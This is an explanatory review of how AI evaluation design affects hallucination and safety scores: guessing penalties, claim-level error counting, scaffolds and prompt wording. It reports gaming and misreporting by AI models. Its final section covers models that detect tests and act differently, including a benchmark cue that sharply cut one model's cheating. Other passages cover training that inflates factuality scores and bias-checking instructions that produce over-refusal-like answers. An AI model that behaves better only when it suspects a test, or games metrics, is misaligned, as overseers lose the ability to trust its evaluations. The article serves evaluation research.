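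A penalty changes the incentive. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − L × (1 − p) on average. This is more than zero only when

p > L / (1 + L)

The threshold is 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. At the break-even penalty of 0.54, it's 35%, which is also the share of Fable's extra answers, compared with Carbon, that were right.

The journal version includes a reversal between two of OpenAI's own models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions:

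| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. Any penalty above 0.08 per wrong answer puts GPT-5-mini first. Hardly anyone who relies on a chatbot for facts would choose a lower penalty, so for most purposes accuracy ranks these two models in the wrong order.

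Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. A model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the net score from 43 to 52. Accuracy also fell and net scores rose for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method for all four models.

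### How far the argument goes

Multiple-choice tests reward guessing more than tests where the model has to write its own answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so guessing scores better than abstaining even for a model that knows nothing. When the model has to write its own answer, an uninformed guess gains almost nothing, so the incentive to guess only matters if the model has some idea of the answer.

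OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, however capable models become, because some questions can't be answered. That seems right. The argument proves what a model built to maximize accuracy would do, but it doesn't measure how strongly benchmark scores have shaped the models people use, so it leaves open how much of their hallucination comes from scoring.

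Training experiments give some support to Kalai and colleagues' explanation. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" during training controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers considerably without much loss of performance, especially in larger models. So training on a scoring rule can produce the behavior that Kalai and colleagues describe, though this doesn't establish that it did so in commercial models.

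### Telling the model the rule

Kalai and colleagues propose that evaluators state the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. When they told the two OpenAI models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of SimpleQA right and o4-mini got 20.2%, which reversed their accuracy ranking. So o4-mini had originally led because it guessed more often.

The AA-Omniscience prompt includes an instruction to be clear when you don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". But it doesn't state that a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. A model could follow this instruction whether it answers when it's 40% sure or only when it's 90% sure. Some of the difference between Fable and Carbon may come from how they interpret the instruction, and the break-even point of 0.54 might move if the prompt stated the penalty.

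Stating the scoring rule helps only if models can apply it, and the evidence on this is mixed. The four large models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), none of the 11 models abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions under five penalty conditions, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. Several of the models did abstain on harder, graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o declined about 21% of those when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points.

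*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of the wording. The main tests used 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt set a confidence threshold for answering. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points.

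These models were mostly responding to the offer of a second option, though an evaluator who saw only the 91% might have concluded that they were carefully following the rule. Results from Kalai and colleagues suggest that larger models may do better, but even for them the form of the offer may matter more than the stakes. Moon reports that in *I-CALM* (2026), a study of incentives for abstention, models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. Two evaluators could therefore use mathematically equivalent rules, one with a penalty and the other with a reward, and get different abstention rates from the same model. However, in a small check, Kalai and colleagues found that the two versions gave similar results.

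*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) takes the opposite approach and applies the penalty without announcing it. It tests products that look up documents before answering. A wrong answer loses four times as many points as a right one gains, so answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or above. The products receive only the question, so the score reflects how often each one abstains by default. Kalai and colleagues accept that this is closer to ordinary use, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A company whose staff will type plain questions into a chatbot should therefore give more weight to a test with an unannounced penalty, but one that writes its own standing instructions can state the rule there and test whether the model follows it.

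## Counting errors by claim, by sentence or by whole answer

A model's response to a short factual question is right, wrong or missing. A biography or legal summary can contain forty claims, most of them true, so the evaluator has to decide what to count.

The unit of counting can change which model looks better. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, against 12.9% of GPT-4o's, but that 22.0% of o3's answers contained at least one major incorrect claim, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. The chart with these figures, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives no margins of error, and gaps this small may be chance. Still, o3 made more claims per answer (7.7 correct ones, against 6.8), so it had more chances to include a mistake.

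### From an answer to a list of claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a method that many later tests adapt. They asked models for biographies and checked them in four steps:

1. A program divides the biography into sentences.
2. A language model breaks each sentence into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
3. A person or a language model checks each fact against Wikipedia.
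4. The evaluator calculates the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, and averages this share over all the biographies.

If an answer contains N atomic facts and S of them have support, then

factual precision = S / N

In Min and colleagues' study, one sentence from a biography of the performer Ylona Garcia, listing three television shows, was split into eight facts. Wikipedia supported four, including her appearance in *ASAP*, but not her appearances in the other two shows. The checkers labeled as irrelevant the last two facts, which said that those two are television shows. Judging by the published totals, irrelevant facts count against the model, so this sentence scores 4/8, or 50%. Dropping the irrelevant facts would give 67%, and requiring the whole sentence to be right would give zero. Min and colleagues chose to score individual facts because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed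 supported and unsupported ones.

The averaging in step 4 also affects the error rate. If one answer has two claims, another has 50, and each answer contains one false claim, averaging the two answers' error rates gives 26%, while pooling all 52 claims gives about 4%.

LongFact (2024) extended this approach to 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. Its checking program, SAFE, searches Google instead of Wikipedia. It also rewrites claims that contain vague references such as "he", and drops claims it rates as irrelevant to the question. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE still extracted some claims that can't be checked, such as "I am 1000% better", and others that don't need checking, such as "3.2 is a number". VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, using the neighboring sentences as context. Human raters preferred its lists of claims over SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

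Recent systems keep the same basic design. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes one that labels each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and counts only supported claims as successes. So an "error" in these tests is often a claim that the checker couldn't confirm. When Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 3%, and were inconclusive for the rest.

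### How two models change places

Model A writes ten sentences with one claim each, and every claim has a 10% chance of being false. Model B also writes ten sentences but puts four claims in each, and every claim has a 5% chance of being false. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.95⁴ for one of B's sentences and 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ for B's whole answer.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
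|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 10% | 5% | B |
| Sentences with an error | 10% | 18.5% | A |
| Answers with an error | 65% | 87% | A |
| True claims per answer | 9 | 38 | B |

A leads on whole answers only because it makes fewer claims. If B made only ten claims per answer, 40% of its answers would contain an error, compared with 65% of A's. An evaluator can test for this by asking both models for answers of the same length.

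The table also assumes that errors are independent, which is often untrue. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get everything about them wrong. If the four claims in each of B's sentences were always true or false together, only 5% of its sentences and 40% of its answers would contain an error, and B would score better on every measure. If B instead made exactly two errors in every answer, always in different sentences, 20% of its sentences and all of its answers would contain an error. The share of false claims and the average number of true claims stay the same in both cases.

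B averages 0.2 false claims per sentence. If its faulty sentences contain two false claims on average, then 10% of its sentences are faulty, the same as A. If they average more than two, B is better by sentence as well as by claim.

### Rankings of real systems

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reported both rates for eight systems that look up legal texts before answering. Each system combines one of four language models with either BM25, which searches by keyword, or E5, which searches by meaning. The table shows results for 149 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, with ranks in brackets.

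| System | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims | Answers with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% (1) | 20.1% (joint 1) |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% (2) | 30.9% (6) |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% (3) | 20.1% (joint 1) |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 10.1 | 3.4% (4) | 20.1% (joint 1) |
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 4.6% (5) | 29.5% (5) |
| E5 + Mixtral | 6.0 | 4.7% (6) | 21.5% (4) |
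| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% (7) | 36.2% (7) |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% (8) | 48.3% (8) |

The two GPT-4 systems have almost the same rate of unsupported claims. But the one with BM25 makes about twice as many claims per answer, and 31% of its answers contain an unsupported claim, compared with 20% for the other. That gap is slightly larger than its margin of error, even if we treat the two scores as separate measurements. BM25 with GPT-4 also has a lower error rate than E5 with Mixtral per claim but a higher one per answer, much like model B compared with model A. Both of those differences are about as large as their margins of error.

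Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings is 0.68. On a second set of 168 questions about a national civil code, it is 0.98, and only two neighboring systems swap places. Answer lengths were more similar on that set, from 4.0 to 7.5 claims, and claim error rates were much further apart, from 1.2% to 17.9%. The choice of unit matters most when models have similar error rates and write answers of very different lengths.

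These results also show that the claim rate and the average number of claims alone can't reliably predict the answer rate. For BM25 with GPT-4 on the GDPR, the independence formula predicts that about 33% of answers will contain an unsupported claim, close to the actual 31%. For BM25 with Llama on the civil code, it predicts about 70%, but the actual figure is 46% because the errors are concentrated in fewer answers. Both predictions are rough because they treat every answer as having average length.

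A whole-answer error rate counts an answer with one error the same as an answer that is mostly false. Most of the flawed answers that Das and colleagues found contained a single unsupported claim, but one had nine. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that about 40% of the answers from stronger models contained exactly one false fact.

### Giving credit for true claims

Factual precision has the opposite problem, because a model can score well by saying very little. Min and colleagues found GPT-4 and ChatGPT about equally precise, although GPT-4's biographies contained 61 facts on average and ChatGPT's contained 37. Stopping early may even raise precision. In their human evaluation, facts near the end of a biography were less accurate, perhaps because they were more obscure or built on earlier mistakes. However, *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found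 no systematic rise in errors toward the end of answers.

HalluHard, the test of multi-turn conversations, checks a fixed number of randomly chosen claims from each answer. This stops long answers from dominating the total. Fan and colleagues say it also reduces the advantage of making fewer, less informative claims, but that advantage remains because a random sample from a short, cautious answer will on average be as accurate as the whole answer. HalluHard scores each programming answer as a whole, so its error rates for programming aren't comparable with those for the other subjects.

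LongFact deals with the problem by also rewarding the number of true claims, up to a target K. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes K as the number of supported facts that a user wants. With P for precision and R for recall,

P = S / N

R = the smaller of S / K and 1

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

An answer with no supported claims scores zero. With K = 32, model A scores 43% and model B scores 97%.

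Ranking models by F1@K instead of precision changes the order a great deal. Song and colleagues tested 16 models on LongFact prompts with K = 32. GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 had the highest precision, 90.8%, but came 13th on F1@32 because its answers averaged only ten sentences. GPT-4o, whose answers averaged 26 sentences, was seventh on precision and first on F1@32. The LongFact results described in *HalluLens* (2025) show a similar reversal. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored 73.5% on F1@64, where GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score, 95.0%.

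The choice of the target, K, can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model C makes 12 claims, all true. It scores 100% with K = 12 but 55% with K = 32, while model B scores 97% with either. Song and colleagues set K for each subject to the median number of claims in all the models' answers. Under that rule, adding several long-winded models to a comparison can raise K and lower a concise model's score, even though the concise model's answers haven't changed. Song and colleagues also warn that F1@K penalizes short, direct answers to questions that don't need long ones.

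F1@K can reward guessing too. As long as an answer has fewer than K true claims, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2 × S / (N + K)

Under this measure, adding a claim raises the score on average if its chance of being true is more than half the current score. For example, an answer that scores 60% would gain on average from an extra claim with only a 35% chance of being true. A developer who optimized for this measure could end up with a model that pads its answers with doubtful claims until it reaches the target.

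*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) replaces the target number with a list of facts that a good answer should include, taken from documents found by a search. Recall is the share of those facts that the answer covers, so adding unrelated facts doesn't raise it. Among six models on 200 LongFact prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest recall (44.4%) and the lowest precision (28.6%). GPT-4o-mini made about a third fewer claims but had nearly the same recall (42.6%) and a precision of 38.6%, so longer answers weren't necessary for covering the important facts.

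### How the splitting method changes the score

Two evaluators who both count claims may still split the same text differently. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) applied seven splitting methods to the same biographies by 12 models. Depending on the method, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 44, and the average FActScore ranged from 24% to 35%.

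The ranking changed much less. GPT-4 came first and ChatGPT second under six of the methods, whose average scores were all between 33% and 35%. Under the seventh, which relied on a grammatical parser, GPT-4 fell to third, just behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. That method often produced claims that weren't in the text, such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree." Only 83% of the claims it extracted from GPT-4's biographies matched what GPT-4 had written, compared with 94% for Alpaca 65B. Removing the unmatched claims moved GPT-4 back above Alpaca, though not above ChatGPT. So splitting text into claims poorly can count errors against a model that it didn't make, possibly more often if the model writes complicated sentences.

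Splitting text into very small claims can also count the same information several times. In an example from Song and colleagues, SAFE turned a statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If only the last claim is false, the model scores 75% for a statement that many readers would call wrong.

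Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that a model can easily exploit scoring by claim. They trained models to write biographies full of trivial or repeated facts, then filtered the extracted claims to keep only distinct, informative ones.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial facts | 83% | 36% |
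| Mistral 7B, repeated facts | 78% | 22% |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82% | 1% |

Without the filter, GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored far higher than Mistral did when Mistral wrote normally. Ordinary chatbots don't write like this, but a developer who trains a model to raise its FActScore could unintentionally push it in this direction.

Splitting can also remove the context that gives a claim its meaning. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without confirming that one strengthened the other. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) notes that forcing a short claim into a fixed template of six slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) produces fragments too vague to check. The proposed remedy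 is to check each fragment again alongside the full claim.

Checking a claim without splitting it can also cause errors. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a checker can accept a three-part claim because strong evidence for two parts hides a contradiction in the third. Splitting exposes the false part, but the evaluator still has to combine the three labels. *CREDENCE* uses the majority label, so a claim with two true parts and one false part would still pass, while *The Warrant Gap* accepts a claim only if every part passes.

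Language models now split simple factual text into claims fairly reliably. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a hand check of 410 claims, in which only one misrepresented the original answer and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. An evaluator should repeat this check for legal or medical arguments, because their claims are harder to separate. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) offers automatic measures of whether a split is complete and correct.

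### When some errors matter more

FActScore gives every fact the same weight. If a 20-claim answer about a drug gets only the dose wrong, its precision is 95%, the same as if it had got only the year of the drug's approval wrong. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested this weakness by slightly altering answers to 6,733 queries so that each answer omitted or falsified key information. Existing measures tended to miss these changes, while measures that weighted claims by relevance and importance detected them more reliably.

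In the drug example, giving the dose ten times the weight of each other claim would lower the score from 95% to 19/29, or 66%. Choosing the weights is difficult. Jafari and colleagues have a language model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and importance to the topic. Two evaluators who split an answer identically and agree on which claims are true could still get different scores if they weighted the claims differently.

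A simpler approach is to count only serious errors, as OpenAI did in its answer-level rate. OpenAI's two rates therefore differ in severity as well as in unit, and either difference could explain why o3 and GPT-4o changed places. Das and colleagues also report a rate that counts only claims the evidence contradicts. On the GDPR questions, E5 with GPT-5 came seventh of eight when they counted answers with any unsupported claim, but first when they counted only answers with a contradicted claim (5.3%). This result needs checking because some systems in the same table have a higher rate for contradicted claims than for all unsupported claims, which should be impossible under the stated definitions.

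### Choosing a unit for a particular use

A researcher who will check every claim before using it can discard the false ones with little trouble. For that researcher, the useful measures are the share of claims that are false and the number that are true, and both favor model B. Someone who needs a complete briefing also needs a measure of recall, meaning the share of the required facts that the answer includes.

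A sentence-level rate suits a product that shows a source beside each sentence, or deletes any sentence it can't verify. If the product deletes one of model B's dense sentences because of a single false claim, it also removes up to three true claims. Even so, B would be left with about 33 true claims per answer, compared with A's nine.

The whole-answer rate is the right measure when nobody will correct the text and one error can spoil it, as with a leaflet for patients or a court filing. Vectara's label for whole summaries suits this use. But the buyer should compare answers of the length the job requires. A clinic that needs ten facts in a leaflet would do better with model B than with model A, even though A has the better whole-answer rate when each model chooses its own length.

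Min and colleagues recommend publishing the average number of facts and the share of unanswered prompts alongside a FActScore. These figures would show whether a model's precision came from writing less or declining difficult prompts. Publishing the label for every claim, along with the sentence and answer it came from, would also let readers calculate whichever rate suits their use.

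## How the task is put to the model

An evaluator can ask a model when the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine, or give it four dates to choose from. The correct answer is the same, but the options make it easier to guess. Evaluators also differ in the software they run a model in, the instructions they give it, and how obvious it is that the task is a test. All of these choices can change scores, and some can change how models rank.

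In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested several of these choices on six models from six developers. The main study used four safety tests and scored 60,112 answers. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards, although one test and one model were added later.

BBQ tests for social bias. A model reads a short passage about two people and says which of them is, for example, bad with computers. If the passage doesn't give the answer, the right choice is that nobody can tell. In the sycophancy test, a user describes their opinions and asks the model for its view, and the model passes if it doesn't just agree. TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, is used in its multiple-choice version. The fourth test combines XSTest and OR-Bench, and checks whether a model refuses harmful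 requests and answers harmless ones that look harmful.

### Answer options and open answers

In a smaller experiment, Gringras gave five of the models 220 questions in two forms, with and without answer options. Some of the questions tested knowledge instead of safety. Gringras fixed the design in advance but did not register it. Higher scores mean safer or more accurate answers, and the changes are calculated from unrounded figures.

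| Test | Questions | With options | Open answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Removing the answer options raised the safety scores by about 5 to 20 points and lowered the MMLU score by 9. On MMLU, the options probably help because recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it. But three of the questions referred to their options and made less sense without them. Excluding those questions reduced the gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points when the models answered in a single call. On the sycophancy test, the options may lower the score by showing the model the answer that would please the user.

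The two forms were also scored differently. A program read the chosen letter when there were options, and a language model judged the open answers. A lenient judge would produce the same gap as a real change in behavior. A second language model reviewed 30 of the open BBQ answers and found no lenient verdicts, but no person re-scored the experiment. The questions about AI used the same judge and showed almost no gap, but this is weak evidence against leniency because there were only ten questions and the margin on the gap runs from −16 to +15 points. The 5 to 20 points are therefore the difference between two combinations of question form and scoring method, and nobody knows how much of it comes from the models' behavior.

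Reading the answer as a letter can also produce errors. Llama 4 tends to reason at length before it answers, and taking the last letter it gave instead of the first raised its BBQ score from 76.7% to 93.0%. In a separate check of agent software, a program read the word "I" in answers such as "I can determine that" as option I. When Gringras fixed the error, the gap between two products shrank from 48 points to 15.

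The form of the question can also affect the ranking. On the multiple-choice version of BBQ, scores ranged from 90.0% for GPT-5.2 to 96.7% for DeepSeek V3.2. Every model scored at least 97.5% on the open-ended version, so it hardly separates them. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 came first in the multiple-choice version, with 57.1% to Claude Opus 4.6's 42.1%, but Opus scored higher than GPT-5.2 in the open-ended version, 75.0% to 60.0%.

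This reversal is uncertain because, with only 70 questions, each 15-point lead has a margin of error of up to about 16 points. In the main study, which had 500 sycophancy questions, all with options, Opus led GPT-5.2 by 49.0% to 42.5%. Still, Opus gained far more from the open form than GPT-5.2 did (33 points against 3), and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

### A direct call and three scaffolds

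A scaffold is software built around a model to split tasks, call tools or combine several answers. The main study compared three scaffolds with a direct call, in which the model receives the instructions and question once, then answers.

- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool, for up to five rounds. It had a calculator, a scratchpad and a search function that covered only the prompt, and it used a tool about a quarter of the time.
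- **Multi-agent:** the model answers, and a second copy of it looks for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false statements. The first copy may then revise its answer once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions. Separate calls, known as workers, each answer one sub-question without seeing the rest. A final call sees the original question and turns the workers' answers into one.

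The models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time in direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold. Both drops are within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points, to 68.6%. With map-reduce, the score fell by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA but rose by 8.4 on the refusal test.

Opus 4.6, one of the six models in the study, also built most of the study's software, which might have favored it. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss is 5.6 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on that model.

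Map-reduce lost points partly because it dropped the answer options. Gringras recorded the internal calls for 150 map-reduce runs and found options in half of the inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 worker inputs. Nearly all the workers were therefore answering open questions, and the final call had to match their answers to options that the workers had not been given.

Adding the options to every worker's prompt recovered much of the lost accuracy. On 200 TruthfulQA and BBQ questions, Opus got 189 right in direct calls, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce once the options were restored. Three other models recovered 40% to 66% of their losses, while Llama 4, which had lost less, recovered nothing. The new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, so seeing the options may not explain all of the improvement.

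The same problem came up by accident when Gringras tested commercial agent software. The program that loaded the BBQ questions left out the answer options, so no model chose "unknown", and the software seemed to make the models severely biased. Reading the exact text the models received exposed the mistake. Anyone comparing two evaluations can likewise read a few prompts from each.

### One scaffold, opposite effects

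Map-reduce changed the average score on the sycophancy test by only 0.4 points, but changed two models' scores substantially. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user.

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
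| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Opus went from first place to well behind GPT-5.2. With map-reduce, the other four models are within four points of one another, which is too close to rank them.

One possible reason is that some models passed the user's opinions on to the workers. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or stated views in its sub-questions for 50% of the items, and Llama 4 did so for 26%. Opus resisted agreeing with the user on 19% of the items where it mentioned them and on 46% of the rest. But Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the items where Opus mentioned the user's views may already have been harder. Llama's gain may also be weak evidence about its resistance to pressure. A scaffold that only made its answers more random would raise a score as low as 11%, because choosing between two answers at random would score 50%.

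Across all four tests, DeepSeek was safer than Llama 4 in direct calls (70.2% to 67.0%), but Llama 4 was safer with map-reduce (67.9% to 55.1%). A company whose product uses map-reduce would pick the worse model for it if it chose between these two by their direct-call scores.

### How much each choice explains

Gringras also found that the choice of test explains 15.1% of the variation in all the pass-or-fail results, and the scaffold 0.5%. These shares don't show that the test matters about 30 times as much as the scaffold for ranking models.

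Most of the 15.1% reflects how difficult the tests are, which doesn't necessarily affect how the models rank. In direct calls, the models passed 91% of BBQ items and 34% of sycophancy items. Overall differences between the models explain 1.5% of the variation, and differences in how each model does from test to test explain 1.9%. Which model looks safer therefore depends at least as much on the test as on any general difference in safety.

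The scaffold's share is small because it describes an average effect. Two of the three scaffolds made little difference on average, and the effects of map-reduce partly canceled out across tests and models. The effect can still be very large in a single case: DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score varied by 47.5 points depending on the scaffold.

### The generalizability coefficient

If an evaluator averages the results into one safety score, would the models keep their positions under other tests and scaffolds? The generalizability coefficient, G, estimates this on a scale from 0 to 1:

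G = V / (V + E)

V is the variance between the models' underlying averages, meaning the scores they would get across all similar tests and scaffolds. E is the error variance from using these particular tests and scaffolds. Gringras found G = 0.251 and V of about 0.00069, which implies that E is about 0.0021. The standard deviation is therefore about 2.6 percentage points for the underlying averages and about 4.5 for the error. On these estimates, the average score reflects the choice of tests and scaffolds more than it reflects the models.

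The 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, mainly because the calculation used only five models. It left out Gemini 3 Pro because an older Gemini model had answered the sycophancy questions in its place. At the bottom of that range the average would be useless for comparing models, and at the top it would be very reliable. The study therefore doesn't establish whether a single safety score is reliable, which is reason enough not to base a decision to release a model on this average alone.

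The estimate of G, 0.251, also depends heavily on the data and method used. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy test, and to 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini despite its missing results. On the data before exclusions it is 0. All three intervals include zero. Gringras projects that using 12 tests and 8 configurations would raise G to about 0.51. Testing more models would narrow the interval. The same tests also give a higher G when the models being compared differ more in safety.

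The individual results can still be reliable. Map-reduce clearly hurt DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, whatever the value of G. The study covers only bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, so it can't show whether tests of whether a model will help with weapons or hacking are as sensitive to the format.

### Instructions, wording and the order of options

A scaffold's instructions can matter more than its structure. On BBQ questions where the passage gives the answer, the multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model looks for bias, lowered the share of correct answers from 84.9% to 67.9%. Gringras then kept the number of calls the same and varied only how strongly the instructions told the model to check for bias. The strongest version lowered BBQ scores for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. On questions where the passage gave the answer, it raised the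 share of "can't tell" responses from 9% to 32%. This resembles over-refusal, since a model looking for bias avoids naming anyone even when the passage gives the answer.

A similarly strong instruction to check for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by 0.4 points for Opus and 18.7 for Llama 4. Adding a "check your answer" step can therefore make the same model look more truthful but worse on a bias test.

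A model's answer can also depend on who appears to be asking. Gringras cites IatroBench, a medical test on which five models gave less information about a case when a patient asked than when a doctor did.

Even the letters attached to the answer options can affect the results. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested small models as content moderators that answer with one letter for "flag" and another for "do not flag". On XSTest, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly flagged 21% of harmless prompts and Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged 34%. Swapping the letters changed the rates to 16% and 14%, so Qwen no longer did better. On Ethics, a second test, the swap raised Gemma's share of missed harmful content from 6% to 46%.

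As with repeated runs, changes like these can alter many answers but barely change the total score. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, varied the prompts of several hallucination tests, for example by shuffling the options. On a medical test called Med-HALT, Llama2-13B-Chat answered more than half of the questions inconsistently, yet its accuracy varied by less than 0.5%. On one question, the basic version of Llama 3 8B chose different wrong drugs as the order changed, while the version trained to follow instructions chose tetracycline every time. Both versions were wrong, but asking again would expose only the basic version's guessing, because the other version repeats the same mistake. Totals aren't always this stable. Gringras cites earlier research in which reordering the options changed accuracy by 13% to 75%.

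Rewording doesn't always change the results. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models which things they would protect, such as a watercolor or a dog left out in the rain, and got similar results from 262 reworded prompts. One language model wrote all the new versions, and the paper warns that other rewordings could still have an effect. But when Zhou and colleagues reworded harmful requests, some verdicts changed from safe to unsafe. Rewording the judge's instructions can reorder the models in the middle of a ranking, according to *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026).

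A question can also contain a false premise, such as "Why did the FDA withdraw the first Ebola vaccine in 2021?" A model may correctly answer that the vaccine is still approved when asked directly, yet make up a reason for the withdrawal when asked this question. A test with many such questions partly measures whether a model will contradict the user, so it may rank models differently from a plain quiz on the same facts. Translating a test can also change its results. A model may detect a harmful request in English but miss it in Hindi, so a buyer whose customers write in Hindi needs results from Hindi prompts.

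### When a model suspects a test

A model may also answer differently because it suspects that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a finding by the firm Neo Research that two models from other developers, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can tell when they are being evaluated.

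A model can suspect a test and still do what it would have done anyway, so the 96% doesn't show how inaccurate the scores are. In its own audit, Anthropic looked for cases in which the suspicion shaped a real choice and found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post in which cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how, or how much, the suspicion changed the model's behavior.

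*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. In each case, an agent ran into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, contrary to the worry that models behave better when tested. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its scores, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was right or wrong. The models that most often stated a wrong guess about a test's purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

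A small experiment on newer models shows how this could affect a comparison. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of attempts, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The gap between the models therefore doubled from 23 to 46 percentage points. The line also hinted at what the test measured, which may be why it had an effect when Hsu and Arnesen's plain statement didn't. peralice calls the results tentative, and they come from a single task. Evaluators could limit the expense of repeating this check by using only part of a larger test, as long as they do it for every model in the comparison.

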